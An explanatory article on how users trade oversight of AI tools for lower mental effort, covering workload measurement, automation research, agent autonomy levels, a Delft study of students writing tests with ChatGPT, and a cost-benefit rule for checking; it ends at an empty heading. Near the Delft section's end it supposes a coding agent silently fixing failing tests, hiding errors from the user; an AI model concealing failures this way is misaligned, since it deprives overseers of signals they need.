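# Human control and over-reliance in AI-assisted work: how users trade oversight for lower mental effort

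## What control, mental effort and over-reliance mean here

Human control in AI-assisted work is a person's power to decide what gets done and how, and to change or reject what an AI tool produces. People often give up some of this control because letting the tool do more of a task takes less mental effort.

An office worker, for instance, has to send a manager five pages on how customers reacted to a price rise. She asks a chatbot for the finished report, skims it for two minutes, thinks it reads well and sends it. Until she sends it, she has full control, because she could rewrite every line or throw the report away. But she has exercised very little oversight, which is the checking and steering a user does to put control into practice when a tool does the work. A user with full power to correct a result may never check it closely enough to find a reason to change it.

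If she had written the report herself, she would have read the customer survey, decided which answers mattered and kept an argument in her head while drafting. Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task demands of a person at the time. Cognitive offloading is using something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a chatbot, to reduce that effort. People do this because mental effort feels unpleasant, as David (2024) found in a meta-analysis across a wide range of people and tasks.

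Whether offloading does harm in the long run is a separate question. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) define amplification as person and tool together outperforming either alone while the person's own ability holds up, and delegation as the tool taking over the reasoning while the person gets worse at working without it. They propose testing the person without the tool at intervals and dividing the change in score by the time between tests. A negative rate points to delegation. So far they have tried this measure only in a computer simulation, so there is no human data behind it.

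Relying on a tool means acting on its output. Over-reliance means accepting the output when it is wrong, or accepting it without the checking that the stakes call for. If the survey shows that 14% of customers left and the chatbot's report gives the figure as 4%, the office worker who sends that report has over-relied. Even if every figure is right, a two-minute skim is too little checking when the manager will use the report to set next year's prices. The same skim may be enough when the manager already knows the figures and wants a page to glance at before a meeting. Researchers can count accepted errors fairly easily, but too little checking is harder to establish because someone has to judge how much the stakes called for.

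The wrong 4% is also a silent defect, an error that no failed test or warning reveals. To catch such errors without checking everything, a user needs good calibration, which means that how sure they are of a result matches how often it is right. If the office worker feels 90% sure of each of a hundred reports and ninety of them are correct, her calibration is good on average, but she still doesn't know which ten to reread.

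### How researchers measure mental effort

Most researchers measure mental effort by asking people to rate it. They usually use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a workload questionnaire that NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s, originally for aviation. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* drew on 16 experiments, from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulations. The final questionnaire has six scales. Each is a line with 20 intervals, and researchers convert a person's mark on it to a number from 0 to 100. The last two columns of the table show invented answers that the office worker might give after writing the report unaided.

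| Scale | What the person rates | Ends of the scale | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering or searching the task required | Low to high | 70 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | Low to high | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the person felt | Low to high | 60 | 4 |
| Performance | How successful and satisfied the person feels | Good to poor | 30 | 2 |
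| Effort | How hard the person had to work to reach that performance | Low to high | 65 | 3 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged the person felt | Low to high | 40 | 1 |

The weights come from a separate step. The NASA manual for the computerised version pairs each scale with every other, which makes 15 pairs, and the person picks the member of each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15:

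(70 × 5 + 5 × 0 + 60 × 4 + 30 × 2 + 65 × 3 + 40 × 1) ÷ 15 = 59

Many researchers skip the weighting and average the six ratings, which gives 45 for the same answers. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, complain that such changes make publications hard to compare. It is unclear which version is better. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which had compared the two versions. The unweighted score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others, and equally sensitive in others.

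A score of 59 means little on its own, because the ratings are relative. They shift with what the person did just before, and people adjust their use of the scale to the range of tasks in the experiment. For this reason, Hart thought a usable "redline", a point above which workload is too high, was still a long way off, though pooling the hundreds of existing studies might help to find one. The questionnaire is therefore best used for comparisons within one study, for example between people who do a task with a tool and people who do it without.

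Even then, the overall score needs careful interpretation because it mixes mental effort with other things. In its instructions, NASA tells participants that there are no effective "rulers" for workload and that people interpret the scales differently; some feel that if they did well, the workload must have been low. This could make the total misleading for work with AI tools, because the performance scale records how successful people believe they were, and a favorable self-rating lowers the total. An office worker who is pleased with a report containing a wrong figure will report a lower workload than one who found the mistake and worried about it. The separate ratings for mental demand and effort reflect cognitive load more closely than the total does.

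*The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* raises a more basic doubt about whether the arithmetic is legitimate. If the step from 20 to 40 on one scale is not the same amount of load as the step from 60 to 80, or as 20 points on another scale, it is hard to say what an average of the ratings measures. People usually give their ratings after the task, but this is less of a problem than one might expect. In two simulation studies cited in the NASA manual, ratings given later over a video replay agreed closely with ratings given during the work.

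Physiological recordings, such as those of the heart or brain, can help check self-reports, but only 6% of the studies in Hart's survey included them. Hart also warns against treating effort as a sign of either good or bad work. People may do well under severe strain, and watching a screen where almost nothing happens can feel very demanding because it is boring.

### What automation leaves to the person

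People who studied control rooms and cockpits were familiar with that last point. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) looked at industrial plants where machines had taken over the routine running. Designers tended to regard the human operator as unreliable and to automate whatever they could. The operator was left with the tasks that designers did not know how to automate, chiefly watching the system and taking over when it failed.

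Bainbridge argued that automation makes both monitoring and taking over control harder. Even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, so an operator who was once experienced may be inexperienced after years of monitoring. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

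Operators also lose their feel for the current situation. Those who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to learn what the process was doing. Someone who steps in suddenly doesn't know this. The office worker is in a similar position, because if she had read the survey, she would have known roughly how many customers left, and the 4% would have looked odd. Handing over the reading, which was perhaps the easy part, made the checking harder.

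A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. If the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person can at best judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

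Not all of this applies to office work. Plant operators and pilots may have only minutes or seconds to respond, whereas the office worker could check the report after lunch. Bainbridge thought people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers, so the limit on sustained attention matters less for someone reading a document. The arguments about fading skill and missing background knowledge apply more strongly, though Bainbridge raised the loss of skill across generations of operators as a concern and had no measurements of it.

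Much of the vocabulary for these problems comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Use is an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped, often because of false alarms. Abuse is designers and managers automating functions without regard for the effect on human performance. Lee and See (2004) give examples of misuse and disuse in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Simply advising people to trust tools less would guard against misuse but encourage disuse.

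Two habits, automation bias and complacency, lie behind much over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. The office worker shows it if she half remembers 14% from the survey, sees 4% in the report and accepts the report's figure. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has worked well so far, as when she stops opening the survey file after thirty good reports. Bainbridge remarked that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time, and experimenters later tested the idea with simulated flight tasks. Neither habit guarantees a bad result on a given day, because the aid may be right.

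Which part of a task the machine does also matters. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. For the office worker's report, these would be collecting the survey answers, working out what they show, choosing what to recommend, and writing and sending the text. She handed over nearly all of this in one request. She could have chosen the recommendation herself and let the chatbot do the rest. That would have been a form of partial control, which means handing over some of a task while keeping a chosen part, such as the idea, the plan or the execution.

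### From completing a line to running the whole task

AI tools have quickly taken on more of these functions. Code completion, which became common among programmers in the early 2020s, suggests the next few words or lines inside the editor, and the programmer accepts or rejects each one while still planning the program. With a chat tool, the user describes what they want and gets back a whole code function or page. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to plan and carry out many steps from one instruction. It may search the web, open files, run code and correct its own mistakes before the user sees anything. With each step from completion to chat to agents, the user has fewer but larger pieces of work to judge.

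Users of chat tools and agents have some choice about this. One-shot prompting means asking for the whole result in one request, as the office worker did. Iterative prompting means asking for it in small steps, such as the main figures from the survey, then an outline, then a draft of each part, and making corrections between steps. This takes more of the user's time but gives them more chances to notice a wrong figure.

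*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, sorts agents by the role they leave to the user. It describes five levels and illustrates each with the same request, for a research report on generative AI use in the United States.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user does or can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search terms, summaries and code as the user works | Plans the work and calls on the agent when needed |
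| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, keeps some tasks, takes over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for preferences and advice | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies passwords, approves or rejects |
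| 5. Observer | Does everything and delivers the report | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

The essay treats the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent sits at a low level if its designers make it consult the user before every action. The essay does not rank the levels from good to bad. It recommends the first for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and considers the fourth well suited to tasks with many small decisions, where it spares users excessive cognitive load and a wrong choice does little harm. It also acknowledges that a user's intervention can make a result worse, for instance when the material is too complex for them to follow. The levels only outline how an agent might behave, and the essay does not test them on users.

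At the fourth level, the user controls the agent through permission prompts, which ask the user to approve a single action before the agent carries it out, such as logging in to a database or deleting a file. This works only if the user reads the prompts and the agent can tell which actions are consequential, which may be hard, according to the essay. The essay lists "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem, because users who have stopped following the work may approve things they never meant to allow. A user who approves every prompt without reading it still has an approver's control, but exercises less oversight than an observer who reads the log.

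## How twelve students shared a testing task with ChatGPT

*How students use generative AI for software testing* (Ardic, Le Dilavrec and Zaidman, 2026) describes a study at Delft University of Technology of how people divide a simple programming task with a chat tool when nobody tells them how to. Between December 2023 and May 2024, the researchers watched twelve students write tests for two short pieces of code. Eleven were in the second or third year of a bachelor's degree and one was a master's student. All had passed a first-year course on software testing. They could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, as much or as little as they liked.

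Each student sat with a researcher and worked on one piece of code and then the other, explaining aloud what they were doing and why. The researchers recorded the screen, kept every prompt and interviewed the student afterwards. This design shows how people choose to work, but it is weak evidence about the effects of those choices, because the students picked their own way of working and those who relied on ChatGPT may have differed from the others in skill or patience.

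### What the students had to write

A unit test is a short piece of code that checks whether another small piece of code works. It runs that code on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the programmer expects. The line that makes the comparison is called an assertion. Programmers collect the tests for a piece of code in a test suite, which they can rerun whenever they change the code.

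The students tested two Java methods (functions) from Apache Commons Lang, a public code library. Each had 20 to 30 lines. `initials` returns the first character of a text and the first character after each delimiter, a character such as a space or comma that separates words. With a space as the delimiter, it turns "Ada Lovelace" into "AL". `substringsBetween` returns every stretch of text between an opening and a closing tag. With square brackets as the tags, it finds "a" and "b" in "[a][b]".

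Writing a test for these methods takes an idea of what to try, such as a text with no delimiter, and Java code that implements the idea and states the expected result.

It is hard to judge a test suite just by reading it. Many programmers look at line coverage, the share of lines that the tests run. But according to PIT's *Real world mutation testing*, the home page of a testing tool for Java, coverage can only identify code that is definitely untested. A suite could run every line and check nothing. Ardic and colleagues therefore also used PIT to measure mutation scores. The tool makes copies of a method, called mutants, each with a deliberate fault, and runs the suite on each one. A mutant is "killed" if a test fails and survives if every test passes.

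Mutation score = killed mutants ÷ all mutants × 100%

For example, `initials` returns an empty result when the list of delimiters is empty. A mutant without this rule would instead return A for "Ada Lovelace". It would survive unless the suite included a test with an empty list, which would fail on the mutant and kill it.

### Who had the idea and who wrote the code

Ardic and colleagues sorted what the students did into four strategies, according to who supplied the idea for a test and who wrote its code. They then identified the dominant strategy in each of the 24 assignments, where an assignment was one student's work on one method.

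| Strategy | Idea | Code | Example | Assignments dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | A student pasted in the method and asked for a full suite covering as many unusual cases as possible | 10 |
| C2 | ChatGPT | Student | A student asked for test cases in pseudocode, an informal outline of code, and wrote the real tests by hand | 1 |
| C3 | Student | ChatGPT | A student listed five cases, including an opening tag with only its last character wrong, and asked for the tests | 1 |
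| C4 | Student | Student | Students wrote, ran and fixed their own tests | 7 |
| Mixed | Both | Both | Most often a combination of C1 and C4 | 5 |

In C2 and C3, the student keeps control of either the code or the idea, but not both. One of these was the main approach in only two assignments. However, three students who mostly worked by hand also took some ideas from ChatGPT, and C3 appeared in four assignments where it was not the main approach.

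Ardic and colleagues traced the assertions in the finished suites to their source. Counting a student's actions would have been misleading, since one request can produce fifteen tests while a student working by hand adds them one at a time. A program isolated each assertion, along with any lines it depended on, and reduced it to its structure and inputs. It then searched the student's conversation with ChatGPT, from the beginning, for a match. The assertion counted as ChatGPT's if one of ChatGPT's answers contained a match, and as the student's otherwise.

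A high share of ChatGPT assertions indicated C1 or C3, and a low share indicated C2 or C4. The researchers chose within each pair based on the actions the student performed most often in the recording. Two of them independently assigned the actions to strategies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The published figures add up to 186 of 404 assertions traced to ChatGPT, or 46%. The share ranged from 51% to 100% in the C1 assignments and from 0% to 12.5% in the C4 assignments. The program could not analyse about a tenth of the assertions, and most of those came from one student who had stored the inputs separately. That student's share of 0% is based on only 4 of 35 assertions.

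These shares measure where a test came from, not whether the student checked it. The comparison ignored the expected result, so an assertion a student had corrected still counted as ChatGPT's. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that `initials` should turn "HelloWorld" into "HW". The right answer is "H" because the text contains no space, and the student corrected it by hand.

Eight of the twelve students kept the same pattern for both methods. The other four showed no general drift towards ChatGPT. One moved from a mixed approach to C1, another did the reverse, and the remaining two ended up with C2 and C3. However, one person in a trial session before the main study gave ChatGPT a more central role in the second task and wrote fewer tests by hand. This might be an early sign of complacency, but two short tasks are too few to tell.

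### Asking for everything at once

Students who left both the idea and the code to ChatGPT (C1) usually asked for the whole suite in a single request. Ardic and colleagues write that 9 of the 10 C1 assignments used one-shot prompting, but their assignment-by-assignment lists of strategies and prompting styles show 8, with iterative prompting in the other two.

Students who worked mainly by hand were more divided, with four iterative assignments and three one-shot. Two of the one-shot cases came from the same student, who wrote a test suite by hand and then asked ChatGPT for a complete one to compare it with. These requests were a means of oversight because the student already had a view of what the suite should contain.

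The twelve students sent 111 prompts, or about nine each. Of these, 72 asked for tests, 17 asked for explanations, 15 asked for help with the rules of the programming language, and 7 asked ChatGPT to reorganise existing test code. More than half of the prompts included the whole source file. In 24 prompts, the student described what a test should check, which is a way to steer the tool without writing code.

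Nine students made a one-shot request at least once, and six of them said in the interview that they could have done the tasks without outside help. Ardic and colleagues conclude that the students preferred speed and convenience to fine-grained control, and that they probably gave up control to reduce their cognitive load. This is plausible, since people who can do a task themselves have little other reason to hand it over. But nobody tested the six without ChatGPT, and they may have overestimated what they could do.

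Students who left both the idea and the code to ChatGPT still did some of the thinking themselves. Every student spent time reading the method, working out its logic or considering whether the test suite was complete, which took between 8% and 40% of the time on an assignment. The researchers had asked them to say aloud what they thought of each answer from ChatGPT, so they had to read it first. Students working alone at home might do less of this thinking.

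### Quality and time

Ardic and colleagues found no clear link between the quality of a test suite and the student's strategy or prompting style. The mutation scores they list average 90% for the C1 assignments, 89% for C4 and 89% for the mixed ones. The single C2 and C3 assignments scored 81% and 86%, but one assignment is too few to judge a strategy. The researchers also looked for "test smells", patterns in test code that may cause trouble later, such as several assertions in one test with no message to show which failed. The strategies did not differ significantly in test smells either. The researchers note that with so few students, they could have missed a real difference.

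The tasks also made it hard for one strategy to outscore another. The library's own tests score 96% on `initials` and 86% on `substringsBetween`. Seventeen of the 24 student suites matched those scores, and none exceeded them. Differences below that level were tiny. The `initials` percentages are consistent with 23 mutants, in which case a suite scoring 91% missed only one more mutant than a suite scoring 96%.

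The two methods the students tested came from an earlier study, so the students can be roughly compared with people who had no AI help. In *How Developers Engineer Test Cases*, Aniche, Treude and Zaidman (2021) observed 13 developers who thought aloud while testing real open-source methods. Six of the developers' test suites cover the same two methods, and these suites have an average mutation score of 79%, compared with 89% for the students' suites. Ardic and colleagues suggest that access to ChatGPT may be a notable advantage.

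Generated test code is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the students who wrote nearly all of their tests by hand also averaged 89%, although they could still ask ChatGPT for ideas and explanations. The two groups may also have faced slightly different faults, since the developers' scores on `initials` (92%, 92%, 84% and 76%) fit a total of 25 mutants better than 23.

The evidence on time is mixed. Students who used C1 tended to finish each assertion faster, but Ardic and colleagues judged the difference too small to support a claim that ChatGPT shortens the task. Total times favor C1 more clearly, averaging about 24 minutes compared with 34 for C4, but the ranges overlap a great deal (12 to 41 minutes for C1 and 22 to 45 for C4). All the C4 assignments also came from only four students, who may have been slower or more thorough than the others.

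ChatGPT saved the students time, but they spent some of it fixing the generated tests. Every student who used one-shot prompting had to change the tests by hand. Most of the changes were simple, such as replacing a wrong expected result.

### A wrong assertion, step by step

One of the generated tests ran `initials` on the text "Customer: Service: Team", with the colon as the only delimiter. ChatGPT gave CST as the expected result, which looks right to anyone who reads the text as three words.

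The method actually takes the first character of the text, which is C, then skips to the first colon and takes the character after it. That character is a space, because the text has a space between the colon and "Service". The same thing happens at the second colon, so the right answer is C followed by two spaces, with no S or T. Ardic and colleagues report that mistakes of this kind were the most common errors in ChatGPT's assertions. They found that its ideas for what to test were generally sound, and students often kept them.

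A student could easily miss this error when reading the test, but running the test reveals it. The computer compares CST with what the method really returns, finds a mismatch and reports a failure. The office worker whose report gives 4% instead of 14% gets no such warning when she opens the file. The Delft students' task had a built-in automatic check, which makes it a mild test of over-reliance.

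A failed test shows only that the assertion and the method disagree, and the student still has to decide which is wrong. A quick way to make the test pass is to copy the method's actual output into the assertion. That was harmless here, because the method did what its documentation describes. If a student did the same with a faulty method, the test would pass and record the fault as correct behavior. To avoid this, the student has to know what the method is supposed to do, and a student who has left both the test idea and the code to ChatGPT may not have worked that out.

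### What the students said about effort, trust and ownership

The evidence that ChatGPT reduced mental effort comes from the interviews. *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (Ardic, Le Dilavrec and Zaidman, 2025), the preprint of the same study, reports how often each theme came up. Students mentioned saved time 13 times and lower cognitive load 10 times. They also mentioned poor quality 13 times, a lack of trust 9 times and a lack of ownership 6 times. These figures count mentions rather than students, so one student could account for several.

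The study did not measure the students' cognitive load. The students did not fill in a NASA-TLX questionnaire, and no group did the same tasks without ChatGPT. Ardic and colleagues instead cite Camilleri, Micallef and Porter, who used that questionnaire on software testing and found that designing test cases was mentally demanding, especially for less experienced testers. Help with test design is therefore likely to reduce mental effort, but this finding does not show how much it did so for these students.

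The complaints about trust and ownership may affect oversight in opposite ways. Students who distrusted ChatGPT second-guessed its tests, even when the tests ran. They had noticed that it gave different answers to similar prompts and that some tests passed without really checking anything. Suspicion is a good reason to look for such silent defects, though looking uses up some of the effort saved. But students also felt less accountable for tests they had not written, and were more inclined to accept them without critical evaluation.

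The students also disagreed about who was in charge. The interviews contain eight mentions of the student supervising ChatGPT and six of ChatGPT supervising the student by suggesting what to test or explaining unfamiliar ideas. All of the students had the same power to reject its output, but some evidently did not see that as their role.

### Experience and complexity

Ardic and colleagues think giving up control worked well in their study because the tasks were simple and little could go wrong. They expect the right amount of control to depend on the user's experience and the task's complexity. They set this out in a grid of four cells, but observed only one of them.

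| | Simple task | Complex task |
|---|---|---|
| **Less experienced user** | **Observed.** Most approaches work. Users often hand over control through one-shot prompting, though some keep part of it | **Conjecture.** Users need more control, and should supply the idea or the code themselves or prompt iteratively |
| **More experienced user** | **Conjecture.** One-shot prompting with little intervention is enough, because the user can judge the result | **Conjecture.** Users prompt iteratively and ask for only parts of the work in one shot, because the tool makes more mistakes |

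"Low" and "high" are relative here, and the grid gives no threshold at which a task becomes complex. Ardic and colleagues would also expect a lack of control to do no harm in the observed cell. Their results don't show whether control matters more as tasks get harder. To find out, someone would have to give students a task that ChatGPT often gets wrong in ways the computer does not report, and compare students who keep some control with those who don't.

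The result may not hold even for all beginners. Mezzaro, Gambi and Fraser, whom Ardic and colleagues cite, found that students who relied heavily on a GPT-based assistant in a game-like learning platform produced fewer effective tests and learned less. Ardic and colleagues suggest that their own students were safer because they had already taken a testing course, so they were practising a skill rather than acquiring it. If so, "less experienced" people who are still learning a skill may need different advice from those who are practising it.

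The twelve students came from one university and had taken much the same course, so they may not have shown every way of working with ChatGPT. The proportions could be quite different among professionals, who would also be testing larger, messier programs, often with colleagues. Everyone tested `initials` first and `substringsBetween` second, so any differences between the two tasks could come from practice or from the methods being tested.

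GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. Ardic and colleagues expected models to make fewer errors in test code as they improved, so that more of the work could be automated. A current coding agent can run the tests it writes and fix the ones that fail, so it would probably replace CST with the right answer before the student saw the test. This would save the student a repair, but it would also hide the kind of failure that made these students look again at what the method does.

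## The view that handing over control is a sensible saving of effort

Some of the Delft students left both the ideas and the code to ChatGPT, and their test suites were about as good as those that other students wrote by hand. Judging by the results, they lost little by giving up control. People who think handing over control is usually sensible would see this as the normal case. They would argue that checking and steering take time and mental effort, that many errors in everyday work do little harm, and that a user is right to skip a check that takes more time and effort than it saves.

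This view assumes that mental effort is a real burden, which people can weigh against other drawbacks, and that the stakes are often low enough for that burden to decide the matter. It does not depend on AI tools being reliable.

### Mental effort as a cost

People were offloading mental work long before chatbots. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, cite tilting one's head to make sense of a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Few people would call either a loss of control.

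In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010), Kool, McGuire and colleagues tested whether people avoid mental effort when they gain nothing else by it. In their first experiment, 43 people chose 500 times between two decks of cards. Each card showed a number, and they had to say whether it was less than five if it was blue, or whether it was even if it was purple. The color matched that of the previous card 90% of the time in one deck but only 10% of the time in the other, so people who chose the second deck had to keep switching between the two judgements. Nobody told them about this difference, but they chose the easier deck on 68% of trials.

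The participants believed the session would last an hour whatever they chose, so they were not trying to finish early. Avoiding mistakes alone does not explain their choices either, because fourteen of them made more errors with the easier deck and still chose it 80% of the time. *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* reports a similar test with 811 people, who chose the easier option 65% of the time. Those with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more, but Kool and colleagues had found that people who were better at this kind of task avoided effort less. It is therefore unclear whether more able people offload more or less than others.

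People accept effort when they have a reason to. This suggests good judgement in a way that a dislike of effort alone does not, since someone who always took the easy option would also skip the checks that matter. In a later experiment, Kool and colleagues had people play a game in which they could win by either filling or clearing a board of 88 squares. Sometimes the number of filled squares suddenly jumped, so that switching to the other strategy became quicker. Unpaid players chose the slower strategy in 43% of these cases, compared with 34% at the start of a game, when they had no strategy to switch from. For players who earned a few cents per finished game, the figures were 32% and 30%, which was not a significant difference, and one cent worked about as well as ten.

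*What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* measured how much reward people would give up to avoid a demanding memory task. They gave up a substantial amount, and they gave up more as the task got harder.

If people weigh effort against value, they should sometimes offload important things too. *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (Gilbert, 2024) models the choice between remembering something and setting a reminder. Memory has limited capacity, while reminders take a small action to set but have almost unlimited capacity. In simulations, the model reproduces an experimental finding from *Value-based routing of delayed intentions into brain-based versus external memory stores* (Dupont, Zhu and Gilbert) that people preferred to offload the most valuable items. High stakes can therefore be a reason to use an outside aid if it is more dependable than one's own memory.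 But unlike a reminder, which repeats the user's own words, a chatbot produces new ones that may be wrong.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) applied the same reasoning to AI in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Their over-reliance on it depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the AI's explanations were to follow and how much money was at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice and not just a fixed bias.

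*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews later evidence that fits this account. Changes that made answers easier to check, such as giving sources, had the most reliable effect on people's checking. General warnings that the AI might be wrong had weaker and more mixed effects. However, direct studies of consumers in real settings are still rare, and a maze in an experiment has a clear right answer, which most office work lacks.

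### When a check is worth making

The weighing can be written as a simple rule. Suppose a tool's result contains a harmful error with probability p, and the error causes a loss L if it gets through. A check costs c and, if there is an error, finds it with probability d. A user who doesn't check expects to lose p × L on average. A user who checks always pays c, and still suffers the loss if there is an error and the check misses it. Checking is therefore better when

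c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

Subtracting p × (1 − d) × L from both sides gives

d × p × L > c

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. Both sides must be in the same unit, such as minutes. In the invented cases below, the office worker from the earlier example uses the same chatbot for two jobs. A wrong item on a meeting agenda would take 10 minutes to sort out, while a wrong figure in the report on the price rise would waste 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, of her colleagues' work.

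| | Meeting agenda | Price report |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error (p) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that a check finds it (d) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Loss if it gets through (L) | 10 minutes | 3,000 minutes |
| Average loss prevented (d × p × L) | 0.4 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Cost of checking (c) | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Better choice | Do not check | Check |

The tool and the check are equally good in both cases, and only the loss from an error differs. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile when that loss exceeds 3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.05) = 75 minutes. The tool would have to be much better to change the decision about the report. She should keep checking until fewer than one report in 800 contains a harmful error.

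The rule assumes that fixing an error takes no time once she has found it. If the repair takes r minutes, L − r replaces L. The value of c should also include how unpleasant the checking is, not just how long it takes. If three minutes of tedious comparison feel as bad to her as ten minutes of other work, then c is 10, and an error that would waste 150 minutes no longer justifies the check. L has to include losses to other people, such as the manager who sets prices based on the report, because someone who counts only her own losses will check too little.

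A check that passes the test is not necessarily the best one. Suppose a two-minute skim of the report finds 10% of errors and so prevents an average loss of 15 minutes, for a net gain of 13. Comparing every line with the survey for half an hour might find 90% of errors, for a net gain of 105 minutes. The three-minute check in the table, in which she compares only the main figures, gains 117. Checking fewer, well-chosen things is often the sensible way to save effort.

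Advice to check everything ignores the time and effort that checking takes. Forty three-minute checks a week, for example, would take two hours. This burden is easy to overlook because researchers have paid it little attention. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that most research on trust and checking concerns high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, and that less is known about how the burden of routine checks adds up in everyday use.

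It also follows that the number of unchecked results is a poor measure of harm. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation of people who influence one another's checking habits, reaches a similar conclusion and measures the harm from over-reliance by regret, which is how much worse a choice is than the best one available. When the simulated AI was poor and the tasks were hard, making checks easier did not reduce regret, so easy checks may not be enough to protect users of a bad tool.

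### When less control is acceptable

Giving up control is easiest to defend when the possible loss is small. That loss depends on both the task and how the person will use the result. A tourist who has a chatbot translate a menu risks a disappointing dinner, but if they have a nut allergy, a mistake in the same translation could put them in hospital.

Being able to undo an action also limits the loss from a mistake. If an agent archives old emails by mistake, the user only has to spend time moving them back. If it deletes them permanently, the loss could be far greater. But an undo button helps only someone who notices the mistake in time, and an email sent to the wrong customer is hard to take back even a minute later.

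Waiting to see whether AI output works is safer when errors are visible. When ChatGPT gave the Delft students the wrong expected result, CST, the test failed, so they knew they had something to fix. A spreadsheet formula that shows an error message also alerts the user, but one that adds up the wrong column gives no warning. How early an error becomes visible also matters. A wrong date on a train ticket is obvious at the station, when it is too late to change the booking cheaply.

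The user should also be able to judge the result, because checking then takes less effort and is more likely to work. For a similar reason, Ardic and colleagues conjectured that experienced users could hand over simple tasks with little intervention.

The rule can mislead someone who lacks this ability. If a person who reads no Japanese checks a Japanese letter, d is close to zero, so the check prevents almost nothing and isn't worth making. But that doesn't make the letter safe to send. The person has to ask whether to use the tool at all, or whether someone else can check the result.

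The user has to compare the time each way of working takes, plus the expected loss from errors. Suppose the office worker would need 60 minutes to write the price report herself, with a 1% chance of a harmful error. Her expected total is 60 + 0.01 × 3,000 = 90 minutes. If she uses the chatbot and makes the three-minute check, the total is 3 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 3,000 = 33 minutes, ignoring the time it takes to write the request. If she uses the chatbot and cannot check the result, it is 0.05 × 3,000 = 150 minutes. With these invented numbers, using the chatbot is better than writing the report herself only if she can check the result.

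Personal value judgements are different because there may be no error to check for. If someone asks a chatbot whether to forgive a friend, the right answer depends on what that person cares about. The classification in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate such cases from ordinary delegation. It rates conversations for "action distortion potential", the risk that arises when users hand over actions or decisions that involve their values.

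| Rating | What the user hands over | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low-stakes or technical tasks, or work that does not involve values | Debugging code, or making a table to compare three apartments that the user then fills in |
| Mild | Some direction on minor decisions | Asking whether to send an email now or in the morning |
| Moderate | Significant decisions, as a regular pattern | Asking again and again whether to text someone, what to write and how long to wait for a reply |
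| Severe | Major life decisions, or decisions in many areas of life | Asking what to do about a career, a relationship and each day's schedule |

The rating of distortion potential depends on whether the work involves values, not on how much of it the tool does. Having a chatbot write a whole midterm paper is rated "none" for a science class but carries some distortion potential for an ethics class. Sharma and colleagues still call the science paper an academic integrity violation that could undermine learning. The rating also doesn't cover factual mistakes, so a chatbot report that gives 4% instead of 14% could be rated "none". The rating therefore supports handing over low-stakes and technical work only as far as values are concerned.

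Sharma and colleagues applied the classification, along with ratings for distorted beliefs and value judgements, to 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe rating, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. This fits the view that much everyday delegation does not affect people's values. An AI model assigned the ratings, and more than 95% were within one level of a human's, though neighbouring levels could still be confused. Some users regretted sending personal messages that the chatbot had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

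### How small risks add up

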